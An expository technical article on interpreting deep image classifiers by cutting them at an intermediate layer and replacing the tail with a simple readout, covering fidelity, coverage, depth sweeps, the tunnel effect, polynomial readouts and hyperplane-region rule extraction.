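# Explaining a deep network by cutting it at an intermediate layer: fidelity and tractability

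## What is cut, what is kept and what is explained

A trained neural network can be explained by cutting it in two at an intermediate layer. The part before the cut stays as it is, and a much simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, replaces everything after it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used this method mostly on image classifiers. Those networks are too large to read, and a simple model of the whole network tends to be wrong too often. The part before the cut remains as hard to read as ever. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the cut, and people cut networks for two different reasons.

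### A chain of layers and a place to cut it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. Each unit in a layer computes one entry in the new list. It multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training sets the weights and biases. The fixed function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). A unit is on for a given input if its output is above zero, and off if its output is zero. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on which units are on and which are off.

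In an image network, a convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image or over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map or feature map, that records its response at each position. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has sixteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every number in the previous layer. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer produces 512 activation maps of 14 by 14, or 100,352 numbers.

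To cut a network is to pick a layer, the cut layer, and write the network's function f as two functions applied in turn:

f(x) = tail(retained(x))

The retained part runs from the input up to and including the cut layer and keeps its trained weights, and the tail is the rest of the network. In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021) write this split as G(ψ(x)) = F(x), where ψ(x) stands for the activation maps after the last convolution and G for the fully connected layers. Nothing is lost at this stage, because the equation only names an intermediate result and so holds exactly for every input. A patent application by four of the same people, *Methods, Systems, and Media for Deep Neural Network Interpretation via Rule Extraction* (Lam, Chu and colleagues, 2022), calls the two parts the "truncated portion" and the "tail portion".

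The approximation comes from replacing the tail with a simple model, called the readout. The retained part and its readout together form the surrogate, which stands in for the full network.

### Scoring a stand-in

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the full network's on a stated set of inputs, whereas accuracy is how often a model's output matches the true label. Craven and Shavlik measured both in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, for which they fitted decision trees to small networks in the mid-1990s. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of the test examples and the tree on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. With two classes, those figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the examples. These examples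 raise the tree's accuracy as a classifier, but they count as errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule or region applies. Many readouts are partial. For example, a rule of the form "if the activations satisfy these conditions, the class is dog" gives no answer for other inputs. Gopinath and colleagues call this quantity "support", define it as the probability that an input satisfies the rule, and estimate it by counting examples in a dataset. Lam and colleagues count the reference images whose activation maps fall inside a region. Reports of a partial readout's fidelity should include its coverage, because a rule can agree perfectly with the network on the inputs it covers even if it covers almost none.

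Tractability for a machine is the computing time an analysis needs, and for a person it is the size of the description. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes simplicity as a widely used practical proxy for transparency. Craven and Shavlik had already relied on this proxy. They found comprehensibility too awkward to measure directly, so they counted the nodes in each tree and the symbols in its tests.

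An explanation can be easy for a computer to evaluate but too long for a person to read. A single flat boundary through the space of VGG-19's last activation maps, for example, has 100,352 coefficients. Conversely, a property that fits on two lines can take a solver hours to check, even on a network of 300 units, as Gopinath and colleagues report for a drone collision-avoidance system. Many such checking problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly as the instances grow. This does not always make them impractical, since Vidal and Ferry point out that modern solvers still solve many large instances.

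### Imitating the tail, or analysing a shorter network

Some people cut a network to explain its later layers. They leave the earlier layers unchanged and look for a readable model of what the later layers do with their activations. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2024) writes the network as g(F(x)), where F extracts features and g classifies them, and fits a decision tree that imitates g alone. The tree explains the output in terms of activations, for example "when these features are strong and those are weak, the output is school bus". It does not show which pixels make those features strong.

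Others cut a network to make it easier to analyze. The surrogate is a shallower network with an unusually simple last step, so an analysis, such as proving that no input in a certain range leads to a certain output, has fewer layers to cover. The retained part is what they are studying, and the readout need not be readable. This aim requires fidelity, because a result about the surrogate carries over to the full network only on inputs where the two agree, or where someone has separately proved that the readout's condition guarantees the tail's output. Gopinath and colleagues use the second approach to split their proofs at an inner layer.

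These two aims favour moving the cut in opposite directions. A late cut makes the tail easy to imitate. The final layer of a typical classifier is a linear map, so training pushes the layers before it towards activations that a linear map can separate by class. If the cut is right before the final layer, a linear readout can reproduce the network exactly, because the tail is itself a linear readout. The explanation then has perfect fidelity but almost no content. The same cut is also nearly useless for someone who wants a shorter network to analyse, since it removes only one layer.

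VGG-19 is a less extreme case. Lam and colleagues cut it after the last convolution, which leaves 16of its 19 weight layers opaque. But a readout at this cut replaces about 86% of the network's parameters. From the layer sizes that Simonyan and Zisserman give, the three fully connected layers hold about 124 million of the 144 million parameters, with 103 million in the first of the three. Replacing them would save a lot of storage, but the other 20 million parameters are the ones that turn pixels into features such as fur or wheels, and that is presumably the part most people have in mind when they ask how a network recognises a dog.

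### From whole-network trees to inner layers

Early surrogates did not cut the network. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm treats the network as a black box that it can query, and grows a tree on the network's labels for the training examples. Where a branch has too few examples, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy the branch's conditions and uses the network to label those too. With a limit of 15 internal nodes, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. This is a good result, but the problems were small. The four tasks had between 13 and 64 input features, whereas VGG-19 takes a photograph as 150,528 numbers. The networks also had only a single layer of hidden units (units between the input and the output).

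Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED (2001) uses a network's hidden layer to extract rules. As Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen explain in *DeepRED* (2016), CRED first fits a tree that predicts the output from the values of the hidden units, which amounts to a readout at a cut. For each condition in that tree, such as "hidden unit 2 is above 0.5", it then fits another tree that predicts the condition from the inputs. Finally, it merges the trees into rules that run from input to output, so the result still imitates the whole network and the hidden layer is only an intermediate step. DeepRED extends this procedure to any number of hidden layers.

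The number of rules can grow quickly when they are merged across layers. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example in which a rule has two conditions, and the layer below has N₁ rules that produce one condition and N₂ that produce the other. Substitution turns the single rule into N₁ × N₂ rules. With ten of each, one rule becomes a hundred, and the next layer down multiplies them again. Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, but they reduced the task to telling one class from the rest and used a network with hidden layers of ten and five units. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) judges the algorithm too computationally demanding for image classification in general. A survey, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), is also pessimistic about decision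 trees for whole networks, which grow large and are hard to extend to images, audio or language.

Stopping at the inner layer was a response to this. Hada and colleagues write that traditional tree-learning algorithms can't produce trees both small and accurate enough to imitate a network, "except in very small problems", and Lam and colleagues say that most simple models of entire networks perform poorly on modern image classifiers. Both groups were proposing alternatives, so their judgments should be discounted somewhat. But Craven and Shavlik had themselves conceded that in some domains a faithful tree might have to be very large, and the arithmetic of rule merging holds regardless of these judgments.

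### A network small enough to cut by hand

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and no biases. Everything about it can be worked out on paper. The first hidden layer computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and the second computes

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b).

The score for class 1 is c − d and the score for class 2 is d − c, so the network outputs class 1 when c is larger than d. For example, the input (1, −1) gives a = 2 and b = 0, then c = 1 and d = 0, so the network outputs class 1.

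If the cut comes after the second hidden layer, the on/off pattern "c on, d off" covers every class-1 input and no others. When c is on, 0.5a exceeds 0.2b, so a exceeds 0.4b. Then −0.5a + 0.1b is negative, and d is off. When c is off, it can't be larger than d, so the input is not in class 1. The readout is perfect, but c and d are already so close to the answer that little is left to explain.

When the cut is moved back to the first hidden layer, on/off patterns no longer always determine the class. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both switch on a and b, but the network puts (1, 0) in class 1 and (4, 3) in class 2. The only first-layer pattern that guarantees class 1 is "a on, b off". Without biases, doubling an input doubles every activation and leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the class depends only on the input's direction and coverage can be measured as an angle. Class 1 spans about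 158°, from about 23° above the x₁ axis (the line x₂ = 3x₁/7, where a equals 0.4b) clockwise to 135° below it. The pattern "a on, b off" spans 90° of that, from 45° to 135° below the axis, so it covers 57% of class 1 for inputs spread evenly around zero.

Dropping the condition on b leaves the pattern "a on", which covers all of class 1 but also includes 22° of directions outside it, such as (4, 3). This pattern is equivalent to x₁ > x₂, a condition one could state without the network.

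A linear readout of the same two activations, at the same cut, does better than on/off patterns. The derivation above already gives one, since class 1 wins exactly when a > 0.4b. This readout uses the sizes of the activations, while the patterns use only whether each is above zero. Gopinath and colleagues chose on/off patterns because they are easy to compute, and left linear combinations of unit values to future work.

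| Cut after | Condition for class 1 | Class-1 inputs covered | Fidelity over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| second hidden layer | c on, d off | 100% | 100% |
| first hidden layer | a on, b off | 57% | 81% |
| first hidden layer | a on | 100% | 94% |
| first hidden layer | a > 0.4b | 100% | 100% |

(The fidelity column treats every input that fails the condition as "not class 1", and counts ties between the two scores the same way.)

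The surrogate's fidelity at the first layer therefore depends on the readout, and could be 81%, 94% or 100%. With the linear readout, the toy network also serves both aims. The surrogate has two hidden units instead of the full network's four, so there are at most 4 on/off patterns to check instead of up to 16. The two networks always agree on whether class 1 wins, so anything proved about that question for the surrogate also holds for the full network. A person can read the surrogate too, but only because a and b are a difference and a sum with negative values set to zero. In VGG-19 cut after its last convolution, by contrast, each number that reaches the readout has been computed through sixteen layers.

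## Choosing the layer at which to cut

The toy network has only two places to cut, and a reader can check both by hand. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has sixteen blocks of layers, and nobody can tell in advance which will give a short and faithful readout. The practical solution is a depth sweep, which fits the same kind of readout after each of several layers and compares the results.

### Running a depth sweep

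A sweep has five steps:

1. List the candidate layers. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used six, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation.
2. Run a set of images through the network once and store the activations at every candidate. This saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could put about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read stored activations at 6,000 a second.
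3. Fit the same kind of readout at each candidate, with the network's own predictions as the targets.
4. Measure fidelity on images kept out of the fitting, and plot it against depth. Plot the size of the readout and the number of activations it takes in as well.
5. Apply a rule fixed beforehand, such as "the earliest layer where a tree of at most 50 nodes agrees with the network on 95% of images". The size limit matters, because a large enough readout could simply relearn the tail.

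In most published sweeps, researchers depart from this procedure at step 3 by training the readout on the true labels and reporting its accuracy. This shows that the class can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network recovers it in the same way.

Accuracy does put limits on fidelity, though. If the network is right on 93% of images and the readout on 60%, they must disagree on at least 33%. If both are right on 93%, they agree on at least 86%, since each is wrong on only 7%. This minimum drops quickly as accuracy falls. Two models that are each right on 60% of images might agree on as few as 20%.

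### Where a network divides cleanly

The sweep can leave out some positions. A layer computes its weighted sums, an affine step (a linear map plus a constant), before applying its activation function, such as ReLU. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that an affine step that keeps distinct inputs distinct cannot change how well a flat boundary separates a class from the rest. To measure separation, they consider all flat boundaries with the whole class on one side and choose the one with the fewest outsiders on that side. If the class has n samples and m outsiders remain, the score is 1 − m/n, so 1 means perfect separation.

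The same is true of the toy network, where a straight line through zero in the input plane can match the network's decision for at most 94% of directions. The first layer's weighted sums, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, only rotate and stretch the plane, so the maximum is still 94%. After the ReLU, the line a = 0.4b matches the decision for 100% of directions. So for a linear readout, the candidate cuts should come after activation functions.

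Skip connections are a bigger constraint on where to cut. A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that compute h + r(h), so each block's input h bypasses the block's layers and is added to their output. If the cut falls inside a block, the original tail needs h as well as the activations at the cut, and f(x) = tail(retained(x)) no longer holds. Cutting after the addition avoids this problem. Alain and Bengio built an extreme case, a 128-layer network with one skip connection around the first half. It learned to classify handwritten digits, but their linear classifiers showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers, so a readout attached there would not have worked.

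The number of activations is the other practical limit. The seventh block of ResNet-50 outputs 512 activation maps of 28 by 28, or 401,408 numbers, so a linear readout for 1,000 classes would need about 401 million weights. Averaging each map to a single number reduces the weights to about half a million. Kaya and colleagues pooled less aggressively, shrinking any map larger than 4 by 4 to that size. Their six classifiers made the network at most about three times larger, compared with up to 18 times larger without pooling. On Inception v3, Alain and Bengio had the most success when they gave each classifier 1,000 activations chosen at random from as many as 426,320.

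Pooling may account for part of any improvement in readouts with depth. It discards where in the image a feature occurs, which probably loses more information in early layers, where the maps are larger. It also gives later readouts more inputs, because later layers have more maps. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048, four times as many as the seventh.

### How early image networks separate the classes

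Most later work builds on a layer-by-layer experiment by Alain and Bengio. They fitted linear classifiers at different depths of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error was 99% on raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error was still falling at the last block, so these results give no obvious place to cut.

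They were surprised that the error fell so steadily, since the training loss depends directly only on the last layer's output. The error doesn't always follow this pattern. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that the early layers of a vision transformer (an image network built on attention instead of convolution) gained linear separability during training and then lost some of it, while a ResNet-50 followed the expected trend. A sweep on a half-trained network could therefore lead to choosing the wrong layer.

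The choice of layer also depends on how fine a distinction the readout has to make. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) includes a sweep across the layers of ResNet-152 in which accuracy at separating animals from objects levelled off around layer 124. Someone who only wants to explain that distinction can cut well before the end.

Individual images differ widely around these averages. Kaya and colleagues attached their six classifiers to a VGG-16 network with its weights frozen. The network was right on 59% of test images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of the images, and the next five, in order, were the first to be right on another 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4%. The final layer was the first to be right on only 4%, and no classifier, internal or final, was right on the remaining 25%. On CIFAR-10,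 an easier set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, 95% of images did not need the network's full depth.

Those shares are generous, because they credit an image to the first classifier that happens to be right, even if a later one changes the answer. On 16% of the Tiny ImageNet images, at least one internal classifier was right but the final answer was wrong. Kaya and colleagues call this "overthinking" and suggest that later layers pick up fine details that lead to wrong answers. Taking the right answer wherever it appeared would have raised accuracy from 59% to 75%, but that requires already knowing the labels.

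As with Craven and Shavlik's trees, a surrogate's correct answer counts as an error if the network's final answer is different. The sixth internal classifier was slightly more accurate than the full network (59.3% against 58.6%), so choosing a layer by accuracy could favour one where the readout corrects the network's mistakes instead of reproducing them.

An early cut can miss a backdoor. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 that had learned to classify any image with a small white square in the corner as "dog". On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. A surrogate cut at the fourth classifier would have left out most of the backdoor, and a sweep over ordinary images would not have revealed the omission.

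### The tunnel effect

In some networks the accuracy curve flattens long before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted linear classifiers to every layer of three kinds of network and recorded where accuracy passed 95% and 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers after that point the tunnel.

| Network | Layers | Images | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
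|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, a linear readout at layer 7 of VGG-19 does nearly as well as the whole network. The twelve tunnel layers that follow mostly compress the activations. Activations within each class move closer together, and the numerical rank of the activations (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) falls to about the number of classes. Adding depth to the fully connected network only lengthened the tunnel, which still started at the fourth layer.

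The original network still depends on the tunnel. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because the final layer needs activations in a particular form. A surrogate avoids this problem because its readout is fitted to the activations at the cut.

The main objection is that all of these experiments used tiny images. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families and fitted 8,604 linear classifiers to their layers. They used a different sign of the tunnel, a drop in how well the activations can be used to classify images from other datasets. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels and four had practically none. More classes, larger images, and random cropping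 and flipping during training all weakened the effect. Of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only two, both versions of ResNet-50, had tunnels, and these were weak.

The two groups also disagree about what the tunnel contains. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on two tasks in turn, each with half of the CIFAR-10 classes. They then put the tunnel saved after the second task into the network saved after the first, and accuracy on the first task stayed at about 92%. When Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38%. With more classes and more varied photographs, the late layers had evidently learned something specific to the task. I expect a cut that works on CIFAR-10 to be too early for most networks people use.

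Training choices also affect where to cut. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) links the compression to the softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. The softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores, affects how far the activations collapse, so two networks with the same architecture may need different cuts if they were trained at different temperatures.

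*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that classifiers on intermediate layers often perform better than classifiers on the second-to-last layer when the test data differ from the training data. This is useful for accuracy, but it suggests that an early surrogate may disagree with its network on unfamiliar images.

### Replacing the tail with polynomials

A more flexible readout might allow an earlier cut. Pelleriti, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals* by replacing the tails of two ResNets with a layer of polynomials followed by a linear layer. Part of their motivation was evidence that the deeper layers of language models contribute less than the earlier ones.

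Suppose the activations of one class lie on the circle u² + v² = 1, and those of another lie inside it. No straight line separates the two classes, but the polynomial u² + v² − 1 is zero on the first and negative on the second, so a single threshold on its absolute value separates them. The set of all polynomials that are zero on a given set of points is called the vanishing ideal of those points, and the method is named after it.

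Real activations are noisy, so Pelleriti and colleagues accept polynomials that are nearly zero. They first compress the activations at the cut to 128 numbers, keeping the directions in which they vary most. For each class, they then search for polynomials of degree five or less whose mean squared value on that class is at most 0.1. They fix the leading coefficient at 1 because otherwise any polynomial would qualify if its coefficients were small enough. Many of the resulting polynomials are also close to zero on other classes, so they don't help distinguish between classes. Pelleriti and colleagues compute each polynomial's average absolute value on every other class, take the lowest average as its score, and discard the polynomials with low scores. The absolute values of the remaining polynomials are the inputs to the linear layer, and further training adjusts that layer and the polynomials'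 coefficients together.

They tried four cuts in each network:

| Network and share of layers kept | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about 30% | 88.62% | 1.86 | 100,798 |
| about 50% | 92.66% | 2.84 | 79,307 |
| about 80% | 92.92% | 4.35 | 71,851 |
| all but the last layer | 93.02% | 9.20 | 62,086 |
| full network | 92.89% | 11.24 | 66,533 |
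| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, about 30% | 71.94% | 3.52 | 42,064 |
| about 50% | 74.03% | 5.88 | 37,611 |
| about 80% | 74.66% | 14.60 | 29,285 |
| all but the last layer | 74.78% | 19.32 | 27,862 |
| full network | 74.75% | 20.35 | 28,253 |

With half of its layers, ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points of accuracy and kept a quarter of its parameters. The earliest cut made it about 1.5 times as fast but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Speeds varied by 15% to 20% between runs, so the small speed differences at the two latest cuts mean little. The parameter counts for ResNet-34 are also doubtful. The appendix describes a table of 6.6 million polynomial coefficients (12,800 by 512), but the totals leave at most 0.67 million parameters for the whole polynomial part. Both can be right only if most of the coefficients are zero and left out of the count.

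Pelleriti and colleagues also compared their polynomial readout with a linear one. On CIFAR-10, the linear readout did no worse when up to about 20% of ResNet-18's final convolutional layers were removed, probably because a flat boundary could already separate the classes. Randomly chosen products of activations did worse than the linear readout until about 30% of the layers were removed. Beyond that, the nonlinear terms helped, and the fitted polynomials did best. On CIFAR-100, the linear readout lost accuracy sharply as the cut moved earlier, while the polynomial readout stayed competitive even when half the layers were removed.

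The unpruned readout also grows as the cut moves earlier, because complexity shifts from the tail into the readout. With 6.7% of ResNet-18's layers removed, the search took 7 seconds and its polynomials used 130 distinct terms. The readout had 128 inputs, which left almost no room for products, so it was close to linear. With 64.5% removed, the search took 1.8 hours and produced 53,132 polynomials built from 8,386 distinct terms.

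This works well for shortening a network but not for explaining it, since even the pruned readout for ResNet-18 has 1,280 polynomials. The study also reports accuracy but not fidelity. The two accuracies imply that the half-length ResNet-18 agrees with the full network on at least 85.6% of test images, but for the half-length ResNet-34 this lower bound is only 48.8%. All eight cuts fall inside residual blocks, before the addition, so none of the readouts replaces a tail that takes only the activations at the cut.

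### Cutting too late

The opposite mistake is to cut too close to the output, as at the toy network's second hidden layer, where one on/off pattern covered all of class 1. Gopinath and colleagues call such a result uninteresting. Because of the tunnel, this can happen well before the last layer. Once the activations have collapsed into one tight cluster per class, any readout amounts to "if the activations are in the dog cluster, answer dog". This rule has excellent fidelity, but it contains no reason that a person could check against the image.

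Numerical rank is more useful than an accuracy curve for detecting a cut that is too late, because the curve is flat at every layer after the classes separate. If the rank has dropped to about the number of classes, the cut is probably too late for an explanation, even if the fidelity is perfect.

### Whether any rule carries over between networks

Results from Kaya and colleagues count against the simplest rule, which is to cut at a fixed fraction of the network's depth or computation. They placed internal classifiers at the same fractions in four architectures. On Tiny ImageNet, the classifier whose accuracy was closest to 80% of the full network's sat at about 45% of the computation in VGG-16 and MobileNet, 60% in ResNet-56 and 75% in a Wide ResNet.

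A threshold on accuracy adapts to the network, but the position of the cut is sensitive to the threshold chosen. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, moving from 95% to 98% shifts the cut from layer 20 to layer 29. Masarczyk and colleagues used 98% to mark the tunnel in most of their plots and 95% for ResNets. Harun and colleagues criticise the threshold because it can miss an earlier decline in performance on other datasets. In one 17-layer VGG-style network, accuracy on the training task reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but performance on other datasets had been declining since layer 9. They prefer to mark the tunnel's start at the layer that does best on those other datasets. They applied this rule to eight architectures, which makes it the most widely tried of these rules, but it selects a layer for reuse on new tasks, not for imitating the original network.

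None of these studies tested a fixed rule for choosing the cut by measuring the surrogate's fidelity on architectures that weren't used to set the rule. Gopinath and colleagues leave the choice to be made for each application. For now, anyone cutting a new network has to run the sweep on that network, with inputs like those the explanation is meant to cover.

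## Describing decisions as regions in the space of activation maps

Lam and colleagues cut VGG-19 after its last convolution and describe the tail's decisions one region at a time. They start from a single image, such as a photograph that the network classifies as a dog, and search for a region around its activation maps that contains the maps of as many other predicted dogs as possible and no predicted cats. The method uses the network's own predictions, so it needs no true labels.

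Hyperplanes form the walls of the region. Each is the set of points t that satisfy W·t + β = 0, where W holds one coefficient per activation. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and it divides the space in two. Several hyperplanes together can enclose a convex polytope, the general version of a triangle or a cube. The readout is then the partial rule that the class is dog if the activations lie on the inner side of every hyperplane.

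### Getting hyperplanes from the class scores

The tail G maps activations t to one score per class. Let ΔG(t) be the highest score minus the second highest. This gap is zero where two classes tie for the highest score, and the network's decision can change only at those points.

Because the tail uses ReLUs, the gap is linear as long as the same units stay on and the same two classes stay in front. Its gradient at an image x therefore gives an exact formula for the gap nearby, and setting that formula to zero gives a hyperplane:

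W = gradient of ΔG at t = ψ(x)

β = ΔG(ψ(x)) − W·ψ(x)

Lam and colleagues compute one hyperplane at each of 50 images sampled from a reference set. They use a sample because the tail's decision boundary has too many pieces to list. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of units, as Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, which applies the same method to networks that classify graphs.

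We can check the formula on the toy network, cut after its first hidden layer. Near the class-1 input (1, −1), the gap between the two class scores is a − 0.4b, so the hyperplane is the line a = 0.4b, which is the true edge of class 1. Near the class-2 input (4, 3), the gap is 0.2b − a, so the formula gives the line a = 0.2b instead. Between these lines both scores are zero and the classes tie, so a = 0.2b is the far edge of the tie, not the edge of class 1.

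A more serious problem arises when the hyperplane lies outside the linear region where the gradient was taken. The gap may change slope before it reaches zero, so the formula may not give a true piece of the decision boundary, although Lam and colleagues state that it always does. The idea of using local gradients comes from *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which proved that a ReLU network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each valid only inside its own polytope.

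Suppose the cut leaves a single activation t, and the dog score exceeds the cat score by 0.5t − 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(t − 5). For an image with t = 7, this gap is 4 and its slope is 1, so the linear formula puts the boundary at t = 3. But the ReLU is off below t = 5, where the slope falls to 0.5, so the true boundary is at t = 1. The hyperplane therefore puts images with t between 1 and 3 on the cat side, although the network classifies them as dogs.

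This is likely to matter in practice. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that images often lie very close to a decision boundary in pixel space but relatively far from one in feature space. A hyperplane computed at an image may therefore have to extend across many linear regions before it gets near the real boundary.

In their patent application, Lam and colleagues get around much of this by computing the gradient at the boundary instead of at an image. They take the starting image, called the seed, and a set of contrasting images that the network puts in another class. For each contrasting image, they run a binary search along the straight line between its activations and the seed's:

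1. Compute a point between the two ends, such as the midpoint, and pass it through the tail.
2. If the tail assigns it to the seed's class, move the seed's end of the line to this point. Otherwise, move the other end.
3. Repeat until the point is still in the seed's class but the gap between the top two scores is almost zero.
4. Compute W and β at that point.

In the one-activation example, with a cat at t = 0, the search tries 3.5, 1.75 and 0.875, then closes in on t = 1. With more than two classes, the class just across the boundary may not be the contrasting image's class, so the application labels each hyperplane with whichever class ranks second at the point found.

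The resulting hyperplane matches the real boundary where the search crossed it, but the real boundary can bend away elsewhere. According to the application, the hyperplanes "sometimes" overlap with the actual decision boundary. The search also passes through blends of two images' activation maps, and perhaps no photograph would produce these blends.

### Choosing which hyperplanes to keep

Using all 50 hyperplanes would usually make the region smaller than necessary, since adding a hyperplane can only cut images off. Lam and colleagues look for a subset P of the sampled hyperplanes that solves

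maximise |P ∩ R| subject to |P ∩ D| ≤ δ

Here R is the set of reference images, D is the set of reference images that the network assigns to a different class from the starting image, and the bars denote the number of them that fall inside the region. Ideally δ would be zero, but a few cats may lie on the dog's side of all 50 hyperplanes, so no choice of hyperplanes from the sample can exclude them. Lam and colleagues set δ to the number of images that cannot be excluded.

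They solve the problem greedily. The region starts as the whole space, and each step adds the hyperplane with the lowest ratio of

dogs newly cut off / cats newly cut off

until at most δ cats remain. If several hyperplanes cost no dogs, the algorithm takes the one that cuts off the most cats. The printed formula has all newly excluded images in the numerator, cats included, but this just adds 1 to every ratio and doesn't affect the ranking.

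The patent application stores the necessary information in two binary matrices, one for images of the seed's class and one for the rest. Each row is an image and each column a hyperplane. An entry is 1 if the image lies on the same side of the hyperplane as the seed, and 0 otherwise. Here is a small example with both matrices in one table:

| Image | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| seed (dog) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
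| dog 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An image is inside the region if its row has a 1 in every chosen column. At the start, H₁ cuts off four cats and no dogs, for a ratio of 0, while H₂ and H₃ each cut off three cats and one dog, for a ratio of 1/3. The algorithm picks H₁, which leaves cats 1 and 6 inside. H₂ would now cut off cat 1 and dog 1, and H₃ would cut off cat 6 and dog 2. Both have a ratio of 1, and the algorithm has to use both to exclude the last two cats. The finished region contains three of the five dogs (the seed, dog 3 and dog 4) and none of the cats.

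H₁ is unnecessary because H₂ and H₃ together exclude all six cats. Lam and colleagues recommend pruning such hyperplanes if a person is going to read the rule. If the rule will serve as a classifier, they instead recommend tightening it by adding every unused hyperplane that excludes no more dogs. H₁ makes no difference to these eleven images, but it shrinks the region, which could exclude a cat that isn't in the table.

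The greedy choice isn't always the best one. Suppose H₁ also cut off dog 3. Its ratio would be 1/4, still the lowest, so the algorithm would pick it first and then add H₂ and H₃. The region would needlessly exclude dog 3. The pruning described in the application wouldn't help, since it only drops hyperplanes that affect neither count.

Lam and colleagues use a greedy method because they class the problem as NP-hard. They prove that it is a case of submodular cost submodular cover. "Submodular" means that returns diminish, so a hyperplane cuts off fewer new images when others have already cut some of them off. Submodular cost submodular cover is NP-hard in general, but that doesn't mean every case of it is hard.

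A more direct argument uses the red-blue set cover problem, in which one must choose sets that cover every blue element and as few red elements as possible. Choosing hyperplanes with δ = 0 is an instance of this problem, with cats as the blue elements, dogs as the red elements, and each hyperplane as the set of images it cuts off. Abidha and Ashok (2022) prove in *Red Blue Set Cover Problem on Axis-Parallel Hyperplanes and Other Objects* that red-blue set cover is NP-hard even when the elements are points in a plane and each set contains the points on one horizontal or vertical line. In 100,352 dimensions, a hyperplane can split a few thousand images in general position in any way, so hyperplanes can reproduce any red-blue problem of that size. Choosing among hyperplanes that come from a trained network may be easier.

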